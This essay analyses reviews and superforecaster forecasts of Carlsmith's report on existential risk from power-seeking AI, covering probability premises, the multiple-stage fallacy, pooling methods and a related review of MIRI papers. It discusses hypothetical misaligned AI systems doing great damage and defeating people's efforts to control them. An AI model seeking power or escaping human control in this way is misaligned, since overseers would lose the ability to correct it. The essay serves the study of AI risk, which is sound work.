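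The passage that most changed the mind of Garfinkel, a less worried reviewer, was about why people might use AI systems they know to be misaligned. Carlsmith had imagined genetically engineered chimpanzees that are brilliant at useful work but want food and entertainment for themselves. Some people would employ them despite the risk, and the chimpanzees could become powerful without deceiving anyone. Nanda thought the report should say more about bias, because its account of these decisions assumed that people weigh pros and cons more rationally than they do.

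### How soon would it happen?

Kokotajlo's argument for early dates started from computation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that 10¹² times as much training computation would be enough to build a transformative system with the methods of 2020. If that probability is spread evenly over the twelve factors of ten, the first six account for

80% × 6/12 = 40%.

Kokotajlo expected developers to cover five or six of those factors within the decade. His argument did not depend on the even spread. He wanted to show that anyone who assigns 80% probability to twelve factors and very little to six is claiming to know surprisingly precisely how much computation such a system needs.

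Carlsmith first objected that Kokotajlo was assuming an even spread. After Kokotajlo drew some graphs, Carlsmith wrote in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he had read the argument "wrongly, and too quickly". He accepted something close to it for anyone who started at 80%, and promised to edit his reply. Kokotajlo had understood Carlsmith's own probability for twelve factors to be 55%, but Carlsmith told him it had since changed to 65%, with 25% for the first six. This is one of the few numbers that visibly changed around the time of a review, though Carlsmith does not say why. By the end, both expected the trends in language models to continue for a while, but they disagreed about whether this would produce APS systems.

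Soares argued more generally that nearly all the specific obstacles experts used to name, such as recognising images or playing Go, had been overcome. Carlsmith answered that neuroscience had also made impressive progress for fifty years and might still be less than halfway to copying a human brain in software. He said he had spent little time on timelines in the report and relied mainly on other people's work, and he put off a bet until he had thought about it more. His answer left the first premise with less support than the reviewers who disputed it might have expected.

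Earlier dates can raise the total risk considerably if early arrival is also more dangerous. Under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader asked Carlsmith to accept at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035, and suggested a 50% chance of catastrophe if they came that soon. Then

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05,

which uses up his whole 5% and leaves no risk at all for the next 35 years. With the 20% that Carlsmith later gave to arrival by 2030, the same sum comes to 10%. But Carlsmith's other credences imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070. To accept the reader's conclusion, he would have had to believe that early systems are several times as dangerous as that.

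### The revised estimate and the later chapter

Carlsmith's note of May 2022 gave his new estimate, more than 10%, without crediting any reviewer. Earlier timelines alone can't explain the rise, because even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the product of his credences would have risen only to about 8%. To get above 10%, he must also have become more worried about a later premise, added risk from scenarios that the premises don't cover, or stopped relying on the product. Nothing in his replies to reviewers explains the rise either. He made his clearest concessions to Garfinkel, and these would lower the estimate if they changed it at all. Soares and Kokotajlo may have persuaded him to raise it, since both had argued that 5% was far too low, and he had published their criticisms five months before the note.

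Carlsmith also kept the structure of the argument. Garfinkel had suggested merging two of the three properties that define an APS system, but the later version of the report still lists all three separately. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith describes his March 2022 talk as a summary of the report.

Oxford University Press published a version of the report in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest estimate of the risk, co-edited the collection. His 2026 paper on instrumental convergence develops the objection he had raised as a reviewer.

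## What did superforecasters make of the same report?

Superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. They thought it more likely than he did that APS systems would be feasible, tempting to build and hard to align, but much less likely that such systems would do enormous damage or end up in control. Carlsmith moved somewhat toward their view, and his reasons for not moving further are only partly convincing.

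### A panel chosen for its record

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. Good Judgment, a firm that recruits them, collected their views on the power-seeking report. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The contract, which Open Philanthropy valued at $231,000, also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

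Open Philanthropy was paying to test its own employee's work. But it had picked some of the earlier reviewers for their views on the report, whereas superforecasters earn their status by forecasting well on unrelated questions. Their median is therefore better evidence of what careful outsiders think, although they are not a random sample of any group.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, filled in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where these and other superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. After a final round in May 2023, the firm took the median of everyone's last forecast, so the headline numbers come from a larger group than the 21 people in the public spreadsheet.

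Seventeen of the 21 forecasters agreed to publish their reviews. Carlsmith made small changes to the spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment. One forecaster had given two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. He also replaced several of another forecaster's 0.01% entries because the written review supported different answers. It is a little awkward for an author to edit his critics' numbers, but he disclosed the changes, and they did not affect the May 2023 medians.

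### More worried, then much less

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

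Multiplying the May 2023 medians for the first three premises gives

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 ≈ 0.42, or 42%,

which is twice Carlsmith's 21%. Adding the fourth premise brings the two sides close together:

0.42 × 0.25 ≈ 0.10, or 10%, against his 13.5%.

So the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 was close to his, at 10% compared with 13.5%. They disagreed much more about the fifth premise, disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Multiplying by these figures gives 0.5% for them and 5.4% for him. These products are only a rough guide, because the group's direct estimate of the overall risk was about five times the product of all six medians.

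The earlier reviewers did not show this pattern. Their median was 65% for high-impact failures, the same as Carlsmith's, and 50% for disempowerment, higher than his. Many of them had spent years in the small field that Karnofsky called insular. They may have understood the danger better as a result, or they may have stopped noticing how much has to happen between a very expensive accident and permanent loss of control.

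Between the two rounds, the superforecasters' estimates rose for each of the first three premises and fell for each of the last three, and their median for the overall risk more than tripled. The change could have come from discussion among the superforecasters, from the new people who joined between the rounds, or from the news, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same months.

### A median that hides the spread

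The 21 superforecasters disagreed about as much as the earlier reviewers had. Three gave an overall probability above 5%, with 15% the highest. Three others gave probabilities below Thorstad's 0.00002%, including one who gave zero. One answered "20% or around 0%".

On the last premise, nine superforecasters gave 95% or more and eight gave 20% or less. Almost none gave an estimate near the median of 76.5%, and a few people switching between high and low estimates could move the median a long way. Its fall to 40% by May 2023 may reflect such switches more than a general loss of confidence in the premise.

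The superforecasters with AI expertise were not more worried overall. The ten AI experts had a median overall probability of 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave a clear number. The experts thought alignment was harder, with a median of 65% against 40%, but their median for high-impact failures was 13.5%, against 40% for the non-experts. With ten or eleven people in each group, these gaps could easily be due to chance, but they count against the idea that the low overall estimate came only from forecasters who knew too little about AI.

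### Why expect the damage to stay limited?

At least 12 of the 21 forecasters gave disempowerment their lowest or joint lowest probability, but they differed on the stage at which they expected disaster to be averted. One AI expert was certain that alignment would be much harder than building dangerous systems, yet gave high-impact failures a probability of 0.001%. That forecaster must expect people to keep the dangerous systems out of use, or to contain them before they do much harm. One of the non-experts was certain both that alignment would be much harder and that high-impact failures would occur, but gave disempowerment 20%, and so expected people to recover from most of the failures.

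Superforecasters in a separate tournament on existential risks gave practical reasons for doubting that AI would drive humanity extinct. The logistics would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to find and kill them. This is a decent argument against extinction, but it is much weaker against Carlsmith's fifth premise, because people in remote villages could survive an AI takeover and still have no say in what happened to the world.

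Another common reason is the very low base rate (how often something has happened in the past) of new technologies causing extinction. A critic who had discussed AI with some superforecasters found that they mainly relied on base rates like this. The critic thought AI was more like the arrival of a smarter species than like earlier technologies. Carlsmith had made the same comparison, using chimpanzees as the example. Forecasters who class AI with electricity and nuclear power will get a low number however carefully they reason. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which past events to compare AI with, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show who has chosen the better comparison.

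The same critic's complaint is weakest for high-impact failures and disempowerment, the premises that depend most on how people and governments respond. An AI takeover would involve armies, governments and attempts to shut the systems down. As one defender of the superforecasters pointed out, predicting the result is partly a matter of geopolitics, in which people who build language models have no special training.

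### AGI and APS systems

The superforecasters also answered four questions that were not in Carlsmith's report. They gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200.

Carlsmith noted that the 40% for AGI by 2070 and the 80% for APS systems by the same year can both be right, despite the apparent tension, because the definitions differ. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some set of powerful tasks, whereas AGI suggests much more general ability. The 80% is also only the probability that someone could afford to build an APS system, while the 40% is the probability that AGI will exist.

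Still, by these numbers, there is no AGI in at least half of the futures where APS systems are feasible by 2070. Systems being feasible but not built cannot explain much of this, since the superforecasters gave a 90% chance of strong incentives to build APS systems once they were feasible. Most of these must be futures in which AI outdoes the best people at things like strategy or hacking but falls well short of them at other tasks. That is possible, but some forecasters may also have set a low bar for planning and strategic awareness. The definitions were loose enough that one forecaster needed two sets of answers.

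A stricter definition can lower the figure further. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the other tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. A forecast of "AGI by 2070" therefore means little without a definition of AGI.

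The 6% figure complicates the headline result. Carlsmith's own credences implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if APS systems became feasible by 2070. For the superforecasters, the corresponding figure is

0.01 / 0.80 = 0.0125, or about 1.3%.

But the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 6% when the question was about AGI and the deadline was 2200. The longer deadline justifies some of the increase, because an AI built in 2065 would have only five years to cause a catastrophe by 2070. The AGI question also counts any loss of control, whether or not it follows Carlsmith's steps. For the danger over the next two centuries, the 6% is probably more relevant than the 1%.

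### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

A year before the final round, Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the gap between his estimate and the group's was larger than the comparison of 5% with 1% suggests. He wrote that he had updated somewhat but not heavily, and he did not give a new estimate.

He had read the superforecasters' written arguments, which had not moved him much, and he invited readers to look at the reviews for themselves. But he also pointed out that judging the forecasts this way has a weakness, because much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration. That is hard to argue about in writing, and it may be where good forecasters have an advantage. A doctor with a good record of diagnosis may not be able to explain every judgment. If the superforecasters' skill is of that kind, their unpersuasive essays are only weak evidence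 against their numbers.

He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, which he considered mostly a matter of philosophy. He was right that a forecasting record gives nobody authority on whether an AI-run future would be bad. This accounts for little of the gap, though. If the superforecasters' 40% becomes his 95%, and their other medians stay the same, the product is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%,

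still a tenth of his original estimate.

Carlsmith also doubted how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. Nobody can check a forecast for 2070 yet, and very small probabilities are hard to check at any distance, because testing someone's one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions of them. This is a strong reason not to treat their 1% as a measurement, but Carlsmith has no record on such questions either, so the same doubt applies to his own figure. The main remaining reason to prefer his figure is his knowledge of the arguments, which the superforecasters had also read.

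Finally, Carlsmith said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. Someone who expects disagreement should react less when it comes. But he acknowledged that the superforecasters' lower figure still had to reduce his confidence if a higher one would have increased it.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose he started at 10%, thought there was a 75% chance that the superforecasters would come out below him, and would have gone up to 16% if they had not. His current estimate has to equal the average of where he might end up, so

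0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × x = 10%, which gives x = 8%.

Carlsmith should then have dropped to 8% on learning that the superforecasters' figure was lower. The more strongly he had expected a lower figure, the smaller the drop should have been. He had made no forecast in advance, but he thought he would have considered a lower figure more likely. That supports a modest change, though it accounts only for the direction of the disagreement. If he had expected them to say 4% and they said 1%, he should have moved further.

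He treated the project as one of several pieces of outside evidence, along with the views of academic economists and investors in financial markets, who did not seem to expect AI to bring explosive growth. This evidence made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. That seems a fair response, but he gave no number, so readers cannot tell whether "somewhat" meant a change of half a percentage point or five.

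### The larger tournament

Carlsmith also compared himself to the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting contest whose participants had underestimated spending on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. One of the institute's summaries lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered one question about extinction from AI, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

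The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. These experts were also a selected group. Of all the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The tournament was also not fully independent of Carlsmith. Its background material cited his estimate, and one participant recalled that roughly an eighth of his group had used Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers.

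Carlsmith wrote that superforecasters generally reach lower figures than he does "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". A tournament participant objected that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own subgroup. Another said only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A third participant thought the organisers had spread people too thinly over 59 questions, and said many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype without looking closely. One participant remembered good discussions in the later stages, so experiences evidently varied by group. These complaints are about the tournament, not the Good Judgment project, where forecasters had a single report to read and a long form to fill in.

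More debate might not have helped much. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading and debating. Afterwards, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, more than 150 times lower.

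The superforecasters in the tournament took the danger from AI more seriously than their low probability estimates suggest. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share of each. A funder deciding on its next grant may find that answer more useful than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

### How the forecasts have held up

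The tournament's short-range questions about AI have started to resolve, and the superforecasters did badly on them. *The 9.7 Percent*, from *You On AI Field Guide*, describes a September 2025 follow-up that looked at the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks. Superforecasters had given those results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than there was. The site is a secondary source, but this finding is consistent with the tournament's low forecast of training costs.

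This is a serious reason not to defer to superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. It is less relevant to the 1% estimate, because the Good Judgment group was already more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Benchmark scores also don't directly show whether governments could contain a dangerous system. Benchmarks are only loosely linked even to timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone may expect high scores and still expect a long wait for human-level AI, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

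Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both the first and eighth rounds of a repeated survey. The superforecasters' most common prediction changed from AI being the technology of the decade in the first round to it being the technology of the century in the eighth, when 43% chose that answer.

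Even if superforecasters expected faster progress, they might still see less danger than the experts do. When superforecasters in the 2022 tournament assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%. The AI experts had given 3% without assuming any arrival date.

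## Does multiplying six probabilities push the estimate down?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid way to estimate the chance that six claims are all true. The result can still be too low, because people may slightly underestimate each probability and the errors compound. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The reviews of the power-seeking report show some signs of it, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. The typical probability assigned to each premise would have to rise from about 61% to about 96% to close that gap, which is a real disagreement about AI.

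### How likely steps add up to an unlikely outcome

Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance ends up with

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

At 90% for each step, the result is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

Raising each of the six probabilities by ten points doubles the answer, and few people could confidently defend a ten-point difference. If each probability is 50%, the result is 1.6%.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes three mistakes that can make an estimate too low when people multiply many probabilities. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that all the earlier steps have come true. They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a step that deserves 98% may get 80%. They also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they multiply by steps that aren't necessary.

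His main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and his more likely mistake was thinking that Trump would have at most a 50% chance at each of the last two stages even after passing the first four.

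A made-up candidate shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he is strong and wins each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 90% chance that he is weak and wins each with a probability of 45%. His chance at the first stage is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.50.

Anyone who uses 50% for all six stages gets 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.10 × 0.95⁶ + 0.90 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.081, or 8.1%,

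which is five times as much. Four wins in a row would raise the chance that he is strong from 10% to 69%, and his chance at the fifth stage to 79%.

Yudkowsky's recommendation never to reason in stages goes too far. The formula is correct if the conditional probabilities are, and listing the steps lets people see where they disagree. People can also name the fallacy instead of making an argument. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* ends by ridiculing the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman quoted the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and also wrote a reply. One reader complained that Yudkowsky wrote as if he could point to the several stages and not need an argument. Another agreed and added that none of the alleged errors was obvious.

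### What the reviewers' numbers show

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall probability. His typical answer was 87%, and six answers of 93% would have multiplied to about 65%. Hardly anyone can notice a six-point error in their own estimate, so he had good reason to distrust the product. His direct estimate could also be wrong, and it may include some risk from scenarios outside the six premises.

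Garfinkel's product came to 0.4%, though he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. That gap is about fivefold, much larger than Kokotajlo's. But Garfinkel had read Carlsmith's 5% estimate before he filled in the form, which may have raised his intuitive figure.

The other reviewers provide little evidence either way. Ten of the twelve gave clear answers on at least five premises, and for nine of those ten, including Garfinkel, the overall figure is within a percentage point of the product. Most of them probably calculated that figure from their other answers.

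In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares got 77% from three premises, then quickly assigned numbers to all six and got 69%. He took the lower result as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy. If so, the extra steps lowered his estimate by only eight percentage points.

He suspected a much larger effect on Carlsmith. People who try to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% on each step, which gives about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". This is some evidence of the effect, but Carlsmith's credences ranged from 40% to 95%, so he was not just writing 50% each time. The three-premise version in his appendix also came to about 5%, whereas halving the number of steps should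 have raised the total if that number had determined his result. This evidence is weaker because he already knew what total he believed when he wrote the shorter version.

Rohin Shah tried the argument with his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, but would now say about 4% because he had probably set the probability of one premise too low. Shah can't have copied Carlsmith's credences, but he used the same six steps, so any bias from the steps would have affected both estimates.

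The superforecasters' form had an extra question about the fallacy, with an explanation that forecasters might not condition properly on earlier premises or might avoid suitably extreme probabilities. They were asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary of the project gives no tally of the answers. Forecasters could also see from the wording that the bias was supposed to run downwards, so those who reported that the product was lower may just have been following the hint.

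The group's medians are easier to compare, but they are misleading. In May 2023 the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.2%, while the median direct estimate was 1%. That gap alone doesn't show the fallacy at work, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Here is a simple case with three people and two premises.

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
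|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Bob | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cleo | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 9% |

The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median product, even when nobody has made a mistake. Here the two premise medians multiply to 81%, while the median product is 9%. If Cleo instead answered 10% on both premises, the medians would multiply to 1%, and the median product would still be 9%.

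In the actual responses, the product is also sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the overall estimate. In September 2022 the superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median overall estimate of 0.3%. The first reviewers' medians also multiplied to more than their median overall estimate. Checking whether a person's product is lower than the overall probability they believe requires individual answers, like Kokotajlo's.

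### Does survival also need many things to go right?

Soares thought it mattered even more which outcome the argument makes hard to reach. In Carlsmith's version, six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. His appendix reverses the argument by listing ways to avoid catastrophe, because he wanted to counteract the habit of treating doubt as a virtue and giving low probabilities to whatever claim is presented. A reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly noted that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very confident to him.

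The reversed version did not satisfy Soares, because any one of the good outcomes is still enough for survival. If each has a 50% chance, humanity survives with a probability of 63/64 in the six-step version and 7/8 in the three-step version. He wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival is the outcome that needs many things. For example, perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offered only as an illustration, the chance of survival is

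0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225, or 22.5%.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that everything depends on whether humanity really needs all three. There is surely some chance of surviving with less time, or of a mediocre research community solving an easy problem. Suppose that people certainly survive if they have all three, and survive half the time if anything is missing. The chance of survival is then

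0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

If people survive 90% of the time when something is missing, the probability of survival rises to 92%. Soares's example shows how easily framing can hide an assumption, but it doesn't show that survival is unlikely.

Carlsmith faced the same question about catastrophes that don't fit his six premises, and he added only a percentage point or two for them. He argued that nearly any story of AI catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage and a loss of human control, and that the main stories also include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He could imagine exceptions, such as people mishandling an easy alignment problem, but doubted they made up close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his estimate would only double to 10%. Soares was thinking mostly of systems that people release by accident, even though nobody finds them attractive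 to use.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many steps, and that a good formulation should show how many. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Leaving out some of those steps would hide how unlikely the prediction is. But he thought that if one underlying fact makes several steps likely together, it should be a separate premise. In Trump's case, that fact might be that he is a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith considered three steps close to the minimum for AI, since it has to arrive, be hard to align, and then defeat people's efforts to control it.

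He was more receptive to the criticism that he had conditioned too little. He agreed that if the first premises turn out to be true, the later ones may become more likely, perhaps because institutions have proved incompetent or because the most pessimistic researchers understand AI better than their critics. He also told Soares that he had been considering revising his probability for disempowerment, because in many of the worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, people may lose control entirely. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%. This may partly explain why he gave more than 10% in May 2022, though he doesn't mention it in his note.

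### Lifland's goal states

Lifland's objection to the report's framing is related. He wanted forecasters to ask how the world might reach a stable state in which nobody can build and release a dangerous system, much as players of strategy board games often aim for a position from which they would be confident of winning. His example was the leading developers agreeing to slow down while safe AI systems police the rest and researchers make much more progress on alignment. Forecasters who think about reaching a stable state have to consider everyone who might build a dangerous system, while those who think about avoiding a catastrophe tend to picture one system or group of systems.

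The number of developers can make a big difference. If each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, and their chances are independent, the probability that none of them does is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Carlsmith agreed that he could say more in his report about the need to reach a state where no one releases such systems. But he thought forecasting a good future was too broad a task, since it would have to cover human misuse of AI, dangers unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but said that even someone forecasting only obvious catastrophes has to consider which states would be stable.

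Lifland makes a good point about how people think, but Carlsmith's fourth premise already covers every system in use, because it is about whether any of them does great damage. A reviewer who considered only one developer misread it. The calculation with 20 developers also assumes that their failures are independent, which may be wrong if they share methods and watch each other's mistakes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite bias, in which a long list of possible routes makes an outcome look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give the outcome a 40% chance, but if the correct figure for each route is 2%, the outcome has an 18% chance.

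### Pooling other people's steps

A 2022 essay claimed to "dissolve" AI risk by pooling many people's estimates. The author wrote it for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, the first backer of the superforecaster project. The survey behind it asked 42 readers of online forums about AI risk to give probabilities for steps adapted from Carlsmith's. These steps assumed that someone invents AGI and dropped his 2070 deadline. A program then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.

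In about half of the runs, the risk was below 3%. One very low answer is enough to make the product tiny, and a high answer on another step can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the runs' odds, converted back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the runs was about 9.65%.

Critics objected that the arithmetic mean gives the right probability when someone doesn't know which of several possible worlds they live in. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and there is an equal chance that either is exactly right. The probability is

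(1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5%.

The odds are 1 to 99 for the first forecaster and 1 to 1 for the second, so the geometric mean of the odds is

√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%.

A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $1 if the first forecaster is right and $50 if the second is. Its average value is $25.50, so anyone who sold it for $9 would lose money on average.

In two large comparisons, the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean at combining forecasts from many people. But a forecaster who usually defends the geometric mean recommends the arithmetic mean for models that contradict each other. The essay's author described the runs as worlds that people might live in, some safe and others dangerous, so the critics' answer is better. The author replied that the spread matters more than any average, because a funder might choose different projects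 for a safe world and a dangerous one. That is reasonable, but 1.6% is still not the probability of catastrophe.

Mixing different people's answers lowered the result even before the author averaged the runs. Suppose the forecaster who said 1% got there from two steps at 10% each, and the one who said 50% from two steps at 71% each. If a program picks each step's answer at random from either forecaster, the possible results are 1%, 7.1%, 7.1% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is about 16%, well below the 25.5% mean of the forecasters' own results. People who give one step a high probability often do the same for the others, and mixing removes that correlation.

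The same thing happened in the survey. When the author kept each person's answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% when answers from different people were mixed. The author thought the patterns in people's answers were too weak to undermine the method, but conceded that mixing might be lowering the result by about half. The headline estimate also depended heavily on extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers on each step raised the geometric mean to about 7%. Nearly all respondents put the risk above 1.6%, so the headline estimate is a poor summary of what they believed.

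The survey was more informative about where people disagreed. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert put the chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two. The two groups mostly agreed on the other steps. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most over whether people would lose control for good.

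### The Analytica model

In 2023, members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, which they described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They used Analytica, a program for building visual models. Users set six sliders for probabilities based on Carlsmith's premises, and the model multiplies them and shows the running product after each step. Users can compare their result with those of Open Philanthropy's reviewers and decide how much weight to give each reviewer.

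The model also includes general arguments that don't fit into steps, such as the worry that people could lose their position to AI as a more capable species. Visitors choose how much weight to give these arguments relative to Carlsmith's premises. This partly addresses the complaint that a list of steps leaves things out, but visitors still have to invent the weights.

The project's members hoped a shared model would help opponents find common ground. They cited a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. AI is a harder case, because reviewers already knew which premises they disagreed about and had little data to settle those disagreements.

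The model gives 9.15% as the reviewers' median, more than three times the median of their own overall answers. It probably calculates this figure by multiplying the reviewers' median answers on each premise, since that gives a similar result. The model also fits a curve to the spread of answers on each premise. Its builders used these curves to estimate that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%, but three of the twelve reviewers in the table do. One reason for the difference may be that Soares's entry in the table rests on three premises, so the model may have left him out. Another possible reason is that fitting each premise separately can mix the answers of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave high probabilities almost throughout, with those of more hopeful reviewers.

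## How have other research reports used outside reviewers?

The effect of outside reviews is clearer in two other cases than in Cotra's or Carlsmith's. In 2016 Open Philanthropy cited reviews of papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when it refused MIRI a larger grant. In 2021 Tom Davidson added notes to a published review of his report on economic growth to show which passages he had rewritten in response.

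### Reviews that set the size of a grant

MIRI is a nonprofit that does mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. Soares, later the most worried reviewer of the power-seeking report, was its executive director. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge because it often fell outside any academic subfield, so the funder asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, its technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, judged how far the work would help make AI safe. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student judged its quality as research. MIRI had asked for one unpublished result to stay confidential, so no outsider reviewed it.

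The academics all filled in the same form, which covered novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, and how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Suggested answers to the last question included a month's work for a graduate student. Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers, without names, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

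One of those papers, "Inductive Coherence", was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so a sensible gambler would give a 10% chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%, because the digit is already fixed. The paper set out conditions that reasonable probabilities should meet and described an algorithm that meets them if it runs for long enough.

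One professor objected that the running time grows double-exponentially. If an input of size n takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. Someone who had to decide soon would also be unable to tell how close the current answer was to the final one. The professor called MIRI's researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". The professor admitted to having only skimmed their other papers.

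The same professor left five of the form's questions blank, including the one about difficulty, and the paper's other outside reviewer felt unable to answer that question. As a result, there was no estimate of how hard this paper's work was, although the form was supposed to make the papers comparable.

A paper about software that checks mathematical proofs did much better. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was still "really unexcited" about it as safety research. They expected AI systems to reason mostly with heuristics rather than by proving theorems. The advisers broadly agreed that MIRI's mathematical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative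 AI within 20 years. Deep learning looks much more likely to do that now than it did in 2016.

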